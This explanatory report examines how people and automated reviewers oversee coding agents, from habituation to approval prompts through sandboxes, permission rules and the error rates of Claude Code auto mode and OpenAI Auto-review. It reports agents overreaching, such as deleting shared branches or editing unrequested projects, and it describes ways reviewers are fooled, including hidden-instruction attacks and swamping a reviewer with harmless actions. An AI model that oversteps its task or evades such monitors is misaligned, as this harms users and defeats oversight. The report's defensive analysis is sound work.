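Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved something without close review, hardly fewer than the 67 per cent of other developers who did. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. The figure was 70 per cent among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, and 43 per cent among those who had not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard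 of more problems and approved more actions.

A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, as a study of code review illustrates. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. The number of comments per review fell by 22 per cent between people's earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over the period.

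Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and all four main agents received updates during the period. The study is good evidence that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they became careless.

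### Getting used to warnings

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating, can begin very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports a brain-imaging experiment in which visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning. The usual explanation is that the brain compares what it sees with a stored model of earlier warnings. If the two look alike, it relies on the model and gives the new warning less attention.

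In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran a field experiment to test whether this changes what people do. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and quizzed them to check that they knew the rule.

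At first, the students rejected 87 per cent of the apps with a forbidden permission. By the end of the three weeks, students who always saw the same style of warning rejected only 55 per cent, while those whose warnings changed in appearance, sometimes with animation, still rejected 76 per cent.

The students still cared about the forbidden permissions, rating their concern afterwards at 6 out of 7 on average. Rarity can't explain the decline either, because more than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and a coding agent can easily produce that many in a few minutes.

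Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to prevent the overall decline. This is one way habituation differs from tiredness, so someone who returns to an agent after a weekend may be rested but still used to the prompts.

Agent prompts resemble the warnings that never changed in style, because the frame stays the same while the command inside it changes. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which the message in a familiar dialog box changed after many repetitions, and only 14 per cent of people noticed at once. The figure in Anthropic's experiment was similar, at 13.6 per cent, but the tasks were too different for the match to mean much.

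### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

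Training doesn't remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned to screen luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

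The main cause seems to be a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller.

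Suppose a reviewer's impression of how dangerous a command is averages 0 for safe commands and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the reviewer refuses everything above 1, they miss 16 per cent of the dangerous commands and wrongly refuse 16 per cent of the safe ones. If they refuse only what is above 1.5, they miss 31 per cent and wrongly refuse 7 per cent. The higher threshold makes them miss almost twice as many dangerous commands, even though their ability to recognise danger has not changed.

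If one command in 100 is dangerous, the higher threshold reduces the reviewer's errors from about 16 to about 7 per 100 commands, because most of the errors were needless refusals. It is a bad choice only because one deleted database can do more harm than many needless refusals.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A developer gets a rough version of this feedback whenever they approve a command and nothing seems to break. This feedback can be misleading, since a command that steals a password may not break anything.

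The effect can come from haste as well as judgement. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct when given the chance. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, giving people this chance did not eliminate the effect. An approval prompt may offer no such chance, because the command can run as soon as the person approves it.

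Reading a command is different from searching a picture, so the percentages may not apply to commands. But the two experiments on agents fit the same pattern, in that people caught a smaller share of unsafe requests when these were rarer. People with the short description caught 45 per cent of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a whole session, caught it 13.6 per cent of the time.

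### When more prompts make an agent less safe

If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about harmless actions can make people worse at catching harmful ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. It is a simulation and not a study of real people. A filter gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

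*r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

where *n* is the number of actions the reviewer has seen so far and *C* is the number they can review before their attention starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent at the 65th.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through whatever the reviewer sees. The table compares three settings of an imaginary filter:

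| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Reviewer's average catch rate | Dangerous actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 4.4 |

With 15 reviews, the reviewer stays alert, but half of the dangerous actions never reach them. With 100, every dangerous action reaches the reviewer, who misses 4.4 of them on average. The middle setting is the safest because the filter lets one dangerous action run and the reviewer misses an average of about 0.5 more.

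Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most of them chosen because they were hard to classify. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64 per cent of actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72 per cent of actions and let 22 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 per cent when the reviewer saw everything.

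The result depends on the filter being good at finding dangerous actions. If the filter in the example chose 40 actions at random, the reviewer would see only about four of the dangerous ones and more than six would go through, which is worse than asking about everything. A filter that sends 40 actions has to include at least six of the ten dangerous ones to do better than 100 prompts.

An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's limits by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a filter sent 88 per cent of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attack had a 40 per cent chance of success after 50 harmless actions. With a filter that sent 26 per cent, the attack didn't begin to work until about 100.

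Turan acknowledges that the shape of the decline is an assumption and that real people make mistakes even when they are fresh. Anthropic's experiment suggests that these mistakes matter a great deal. As a rough illustration, suppose the reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5 per cent after that. Sending the reviewer all 100 actions would let 8.9 of the 10 dangerous ones through, and sending only the riskiest 40 would let 8.5 through. The filter would save the reviewer 60 decisions, but most of the dangerous actions would still run.

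## Sandboxes and permission rules set in advance

People who answer approval prompts have to decide in the middle of a task, often after dozens of similar prompts. With a sandbox or a permission rule, they decide before the agent starts, and software applies the decision every time. The protection then doesn't depend on how alert they are during the task, but they have to set the right limits before they know what the agent will try, which is hard.

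### How a sandbox confines an agent

Claude Code's sandbox restricts file access and network access separately. By default, a command inside it can write only to the project folder, though it can read almost everything on the computer. All network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses. The list of approved addresses starts empty, and Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new one. According to OpenAI, Codex also typically confines commands to the project folder and starts with network access turned off.

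The file and network limits are each weak without the other. In the earlier "cargo build" example, a malicious package reads the user's SSH key. Claude Code's default file limits would not prevent this, because they let sandboxed commands read the folders that hold SSH keys and cloud passwords unless the user blocks access. The network limit would stop the package from sending the key to an unapproved address. But if the package could write anywhere on the computer, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and have that program send the key.

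The network limit is also fairly crude, because the proxy checks the name of the site but doesn't read the encrypted traffic. A user who approves github.com so that the agent can download code has also approved a place where malicious code could upload the user's files.

Sandboxing alone doesn't remove any prompts. Claude Code has two sandbox modes with identical restrictions. One prompts the user about commands as before, and the other, called auto-allow, runs them without prompting because the user has accepted in advance whatever a command can do inside the sandbox. Even in auto-allow mode, Claude Code prompts the user before a command deletes the home folder or another critical location. It also prompts the user about commands that can't run inside the sandbox, unless a permission rule already allows them.

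The sandbox covers shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and any programs they start. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. Locally installed tool servers also run outside it, with the user's full access.

### What 84 per cent fewer prompts leaves out

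Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. It doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method of comparison. A large reduction is plausible because without the sandbox Claude Code asked before most commands and edits. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

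The makers of Cursor, another coding agent, found a smaller effect. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. It doesn't define a stop or say whether the two groups did similar work. Only a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox, so the people who used it may have differed from those who didn't. We can't tell from the two companies' figures which sandbox saves more effort.

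Neither company reports how much human time its sandbox saved in a typical task. In the earlier billing example, the developer answered 12 prompts at ten seconds each during a 22-minute job. Removing 84 per cent of those prompts would save about 100 seconds, or 8 per cent of the job. The saving would be larger if each interruption also broke the developer's concentration on something else. It would be smaller if the remaining prompts took longer to answer. This is likely, because a sandbox removes the prompt for a routine test run but keeps the one for contacting an unfamiliar server.

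Anthropic also doesn't report a catch rate with its figure. Someone who sees two prompts instead of twelve might read them more carefully, but the article has no data on this. It doesn't report how long people spent reviewing the finished work either, although a sandboxed agent can change many project files before anyone looks.

Some of the effort may shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

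### Setting up a sandbox and keeping it usable

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. On a Mac, Claude Code's sandbox needs no installation. On Linux, the user may have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu can also require a change to the system's security settings. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, so a user who overlooks the warning may wrongly assume that commands are sandboxed.

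A sandbox that works as intended also blocks legitimate work. Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolated packages, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. The testing tool Jest can hang, and several tools for GitHub and cloud services may fail to make secure connections on a Mac. Haugland and colleagues found that even basic test and build steps often need unexpected privileges. In their early tests, Cursor's agents kept retrying the same blocked command. The team improved this by having the error message name the restriction and sometimes advise the agent to request more access. This helps the agent continue, but each request can mean another approval prompt for the user.

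Users deal with blocked work by making exceptions. They can list programs to always run outside the sandbox, or approve a second attempt outside it when a command fails. An exception for a whole program can be very broad. Anthropic recommends one for Docker in its documentation, but also warns that access to Docker's control channel effectively gives access to the whole machine. A narrower fix is to give the program access to one extra folder. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to first adjust the boundary with small additions if too many routine actions need review.

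A sandbox saves time overall only if avoiding prompts saves more time than setup and troubleshooting take. At 100 seconds saved per job, a developer would recover an hour of setup and troubleshooting after about 36 jobs like the billing fix. A developer who uses agents all day might do that many within a week or two, provided the sandbox needs little further attention.

Many people don't use a separate sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents, mostly recruited through his own professional and university networks. Of these, 26 used a sandbox or similar isolation, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Among the 33 who had used one, 8 complained about setting everything up from scratch, 8 about networking, and 7 about sharing files with the rest of the computer. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

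Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, while only 9 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort. Seven said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so some of the apparent non-users probably did have one. Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal, and a third of his respondents worked in security.

Anthropic chose a more rigid boundary for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it doesn't expect users without technical training to judge shell commands. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user selects. This spares users many difficult decisions, but companies' security teams could not use their monitoring software to track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that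 this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Rules that allow almost anything

A permission rule for shell commands matches the wording of the command. It can be narrow enough to allow only one particular test command, or broad enough to allow any command that begins with "python". The broad rule permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords and contact other computers.

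Broad rules are common. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had essentially equivalent rules for Python or similar languages. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule, so either 48 per cent or about 24 per cent of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands.

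These rules save effort because nobody checks the commands any more, which is risky unless something else, such as a sandbox, limits the damage.

A broad rule can also weaken the sandbox. According to the handbook, when a command fails inside the sandbox and Claude Code retries it outside, a matching permission rule lets it run without a prompt. A Python command that the sandbox blocks could therefore run outside it without the user's knowledge if the user has a general rule allowing Python, even though they may believe the sandbox and the rule give them two layers of protection. An organisation can prevent this by turning off retries outside the sandbox, but then more legitimate commands will fail.

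Software can help people write narrower rules. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how an agent called OpenCode uses a list of about 130 commands to determine how far each "always allow" approval extends. If a user approves a "git commit", which records a set of changes, OpenCode creates a rule for that operation rather than for everything the git program can do. But OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox, and by default it allows almost any action inside the project.

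### Three ways to supervise the same day

People who can't read commands find it hard to use rules based on them. Yan instead tested rules based on consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The 113 participants were adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Yan recruited them online on 4 and 5 August 2026 and paid each $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

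Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
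- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

Yan compared three designs. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had an automated reviewer, which allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. This reviewer never blocked an action itself, unlike the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex.

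The remaining participants set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve everything | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
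|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Intervention time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 s | 12.0 s | 9.0 s |

The time per prompt for standing rules doesn't include the time spent writing them, about 31 seconds per person. Most required actions went ahead in all three designs, so the differences in blocking don't reflect a general tendency to refuse.

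The automated reviewer reduced prompts by 44 per cent but intervention time by only 16 per cent, because each remaining prompt took about half as long again. The most likely reason is that the reviewer removed the easy decisions. Adding a confirmed trip to a calendar, for example, takes less thought than deleting a timesheet. If people spent as long on the ten remaining prompts as they would have without the reviewer, the eight that disappeared had taken less than 3 seconds each. People may also have read each prompt more carefully because there were fewer.

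The extra time per prompt did not lead to better decisions. Participants in both designs were shown all 7 cases of overreach, and those with the automated reviewer blocked slightly fewer, though the difference may be due to chance. If sandboxes also remove mainly the easy prompts, Anthropic's 84 per cent reduction in prompts would save much less than 84 per cent of the time.

### Why people chose "ask"

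The 35 people with standing rules wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so most of the rules decided nothing in advance. These participants saw 7.1 fewer prompts than people who approved everything, but 5 of those prompts disappeared because no rule covered the action. The rules themselves removed only about 2 prompts per person.

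"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most categories. Spending money, for example, covered both a ride the user needed and a lounge pass nobody had requested. "Never" would have blocked the ride, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass. Before the task, Yan had asked participants about two examples from each category. In 53 of the 66 cases where someone answered the two differently, they chose "ask" as the rule.

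But mixed categories don't explain every choice. In 22 cases, a participant answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but the participant set the matching rule in only 11 of them. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know what the assistant would do that day, and they may have wanted it to be able to open a bank account if there was a good reason.

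The "ask" rules then sent 199 cases of overreach to participants, who approved 133, or 67 per cent. People who decided on every action individually approved only 40 per cent of such cases. The approval rate was higher under "ask" rules for each of the seven actions. For reading private messages, participants approved 17 of 23 cases under "ask" rules, compared with 12 of 34 when they decided on every action.

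Some of this gap is a selection effect. People strongly opposed to an assistant reading their messages could choose "never" and would then not see the prompt, so those who did see it were more permissive. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because across all participants and routes, 60 per cent of overreach went ahead with standing rules, compared with 40 per cent when people had to approve every action.

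Yan's study can't show why people approved so many actions. They may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, or taken each prompt as a sign that the assistant was following their instructions. Some may have changed their minds when they saw a specific action. In 56 cases, a participant said before the task that the assistant should never do something, but then chose "ask" for that category and saw the action in a prompt. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, so those with weaker protection did not seem to notice that it was weaker.

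Overreach in this study was also sometimes welcome. Even among participants who reviewed every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport, which might save someone a wasted trip. But the result holds without that action, with approval rates of 32 per cent for people who reviewed every action and 61 per cent for people answering prompts under an "ask" rule.

### When writing rules pays for itself

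Participants spent about 31 seconds writing four rules, or just under 8 seconds each. People who approved everything took about as long to answer one prompt, so in this experiment a rule made up for the time spent writing it once it had eliminated a single prompt. An "ask" rule saved no time because it left every prompt in place.

For the design as a whole, participants spent 97.6 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142.1 seconds for people who approved everything. The 44.5-second difference would make up for the time spent writing rules after about 13 of the 18 actions. This estimate overstates the savings from the rules, because it includes the five actions that no rule covered. People's own rules settled about two prompts per day, which would save about 17 seconds a day, so it would take nearly two days to recover the writing time.

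The estimate is very uncertain. Yan's 95 per cent interval for the difference in total time runs from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6 seconds. If writing the rules takes 31 seconds, the whole design could break even in less than half a day or only after about three days. Rules for a coding agent may take much longer to write, but they may also handle the same request dozens of times a day.

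Any time saved also came with weaker protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with having to approve every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). That amounts to about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person per day. If undoing each one took more than about half a minute, the daily time saving would disappear, and some actions, such as permanently deleting a timesheet, can't be undone.

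More specific rules might work better. Yan suggests that a system could detect when someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, then offer a rule for that recipient only. The user would have to confirm each new rule, but someone who approves messages out of habit may confirm rules the same way.

Software would also have to recognise consequences reliably. Yan built a separate system that uses a language model to judge, from a tool's name and description, whether the tool can spend, send, delete and so on. In a simulation with "never" rules, the system missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. The main experiment avoided such errors because Yan assigned the categories by hand, so the same rules would probably protect people less well in a real product.

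### How far Yan's results apply elsewhere

The experiment lasted one short session, and nothing real was at stake. People might write better rules after a month with an assistant that could spend their own money, or they might tire of the prompts and start choosing "allow". The four categories were also broad, so the results don't show how people would use more precise rules.

Assignment to the three designs was only partly random. The application initially assigned people at random, but too few ended up with standing rules, so Yan later recruited more people for that group alone. Only 16 of its 35 members were randomly assigned. When only those 16 are counted, standing rules still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving everything, with an interval of 9.8 to 40.2 points. The later recruits therefore don't account for the result, though 16 people is a small group.

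The evidence for a difference between standing rules and the automated reviewer is weaker. The estimated difference was 14.5 points, with an interval of 3.2 to 25.8, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

People asked to approve every action in Yan's study blocked 60 per cent of overreach, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Yan's participants had a much easier task, so this doesn't mean that people without software experience are better supervisors. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and rare dangers are easier to miss. Yan's prompts also used plain language, such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command.

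The instructions also helped. Yan's participants knew what the assistant was supposed to do that day, which made an unrequested purchase easier to recognise. Yan also told them their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, believed they were in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted it.

### Overreach inside permitted limits

Software practitioners set limits in advance, but the limits don't always match what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 50.5 per cent said they constrain the agent before it starts. One interviewee described folders the agent must not touch and commands it must not use.

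In the survey, 82.2 per cent of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention there. Anthropic likewise argues that a tight boundary around an agent lets people relax their oversight. That is sensible for damage outside the boundary, but the agent can still damage the project inside it, which may be what the person would least like to lose.

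People may also overestimate what the boundary covers. In the survey, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yet by default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the files that hold cloud passwords. A practitioner who turns on the sandbox and relaxes may have granted access they would refuse if asked directly.

An agent can stray from its task even within a well-chosen boundary. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, which introduces a project to new readers. Neither agent necessarily broke a rule. The practitioners had to notice the unwanted changes themselves and decide what to do about them.

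The first interviewee could have avoided the problem by opening only one project's folder to the agent, but would then have had to set a new boundary for each task and widen it whenever a task involved two projects. A tighter folder limit would not have helped with the README, because it sits among the files that the agent needs to edit. A permission rule could have protected the README, but only if the practitioner had thought to set one beforehand, and the rule would get in the way the next time the README needed updating.

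## Automated reviewers that approve actions in a person's place

A permission rule can't tell whether a task requires a particular README edit, but an automated reviewer might be able to, because it receives the user's request along with the proposed action. Neither Anthropic's reviewer nor OpenAI's would normally check that edit, though, because both companies let agents change files inside the project without review. They use reviewers only for actions they consider riskier, so a reviewer's value depends partly on which actions reach it.

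### One action through auto mode

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting that turns on the automated reviewer. Suppose a developer in this mode asks the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can be on the developer's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this case from its internal incident log.

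Claude Code first compares the command with the developer's permission rules. A matching rule usually decides whether the command runs, but auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command. Claude Code then skips review for read-only actions, such as listing the branches, and for most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits to avoid delays and because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control software, which records changes to a project.

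The deletion is neither of these, so it goes to the reviewer, a language model that receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool requests. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't check facts that appear only in that output, such as who created each branch.

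The reviewer starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags the deletion, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. It should refuse, because "clean up" may have meant only the branches on the developer's own computer, and the deletion is hard to reverse.

The refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. The agent might then delete only the local branches, or ask the developer which ones to remove. The developer sees a notification and can approve the blocked action, but doesn't have to respond.

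After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to approval prompts. Auto mode resumes when the developer approves the action in the prompt. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't execute and the agent continues, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The developer's wording matters more in auto mode than it did with permission prompts. If the developer writes "don't push", the reviewer should block any attempt to send changes to the server. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, so the reviewer can lose it when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. To approve a force push, which overwrites the history on the server, the developer has to name the branch; "you can force-push" is not enough on its own. Some of the effort saved on prompts therefore goes into writing more careful instructions.

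### Review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Auto-review examines far fewer kinds of action because it handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as contacting a website or editing a file in another folder. It would normally review a command to delete branches on a server, because that requires network access, but it would not review a command that wrecked the project's own source files, because those are inside the sandbox.

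OpenAI's reviewer is a second Codex agent whose only job is to review the main agent's actions. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it receives the output of the main agent's commands and the agent's messages to the user, though not its hidden reasoning. This extra information could help it establish who owns a branch, but also exposes it to any hostile text in the output. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, but OpenAI reports that it rarely does. Anthropic found that its own reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and command outputs. Neither company has published any other test that isolates how this information affects its own reviewer's mistakes.

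A refusal in Codex also goes to the agent, which has to find a substantially safer route or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry again and can still refuse it.

### Fewer stops and longer runs

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

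| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody. With Auto-review, only 3 did, which is 240 times fewer and consistent with OpenAI's claim of "roughly 200x". The ratio is imprecise because it rests on so few interruptions, and a fourth would have lowered it to 180. The sandbox spared people more approvals than Auto-review did, since 92.8 per cent of the actions needed no approval in either mode.

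The time saved is less dramatic than the ratio. If a typical task takes 200 actions, the 10,000 actions make up 50 tasks, and auto-review removes about 14 stops from each. At ten seconds per stop, that saves about 2 minutes 20 seconds of human attention per task, close to the two minutes of prompts in the earlier billing example.

The agent may save much more time than the person does. If the developer is elsewhere and takes five minutes to notice each prompt, 14 prompts leave the agent idle for 70 minutes. Without the prompts, the developer can go to lunch and come back to finished work.

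Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This figure compares lengths of time, whereas OpenAI's counts stops for approval. Vorwerck doesn't define "interruption". If the term includes the agent's own questions, the ratio could be only nine even if the reviewer removed every approval prompt.

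For example, suppose an agent works for two hours and stops 45 times, 40 times for approval and 5 times to ask what the user wants. It works for an average of 2.7 minutes between stops. Without the 40 approval stops, it would average 24 minutes, nine times as long. By OpenAI's method, approval stops would have fallen from 40 to zero, and the ratio would be infinite.

The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares Auto-review with manual approval at the sandbox boundary, using its own staff's work. Anthropic compares auto mode with a default that asked for approval before most commands and edits, and its figure covers all Claude Code use. People may also give longer tasks to an agent in auto mode, which would lengthen the runs even if the reviewer made no difference.

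Some of the ninefold increase may come from auto mode encouraging the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, rather than from the reviewer. This reduces interruptions, but it can leave the user with more to correct afterwards if the agent guesses wrong about what they wanted.

### False alarms and misses

Anthropic and OpenAI have published these error rates for their reviewers:

| Source | What the reviewer judged | Number of cases | Errors |
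|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly refused |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | Not given | 0.9% refused |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial cases of overreach | Not given | 9.7% missed |
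| Anthropic, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

Anthropic's 17 per cent is the most informative of these miss rates because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. It is also very uncertain, since it corresponds to about 9 misses among 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may be worse at catching.

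In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

The slower reasoning step makes the reviewer less disruptive but also less safe. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overreaching actions. Adding the reasoning step cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent (from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 ordinary actions) but raised misses to 17 per cent.

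If 10 of roughly 10,000 actions are overreach, a reviewer with these error rates stops about 8 of them and wrongly refuses about 40 safe ones, so five in six refusals are mistakes. A person who had to check each refusal would soon learn to dismiss them. Auto mode largely avoids this by returning refusals to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job.

OpenAI's false-alarm figure for Auto-review may be too high. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1 per cent of them. But users approve many requests without reading them properly, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9 per cent.

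Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of the artificial overreach, compared with the 83 per cent implied by Anthropic's test, but the two tests used different cases, and artificial ones may be easier to recognise. OpenAI's reviewer also caught 99.3 per cent of artificial attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. That figure covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2 per cent when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data. They argue that this was mainly because the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

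Both companies' testers have misled these reviewers into allowing actions they should have blocked. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared successful attacks with Anthropic, Anthropic gave its reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

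Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test hidden instructions in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83 per cent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

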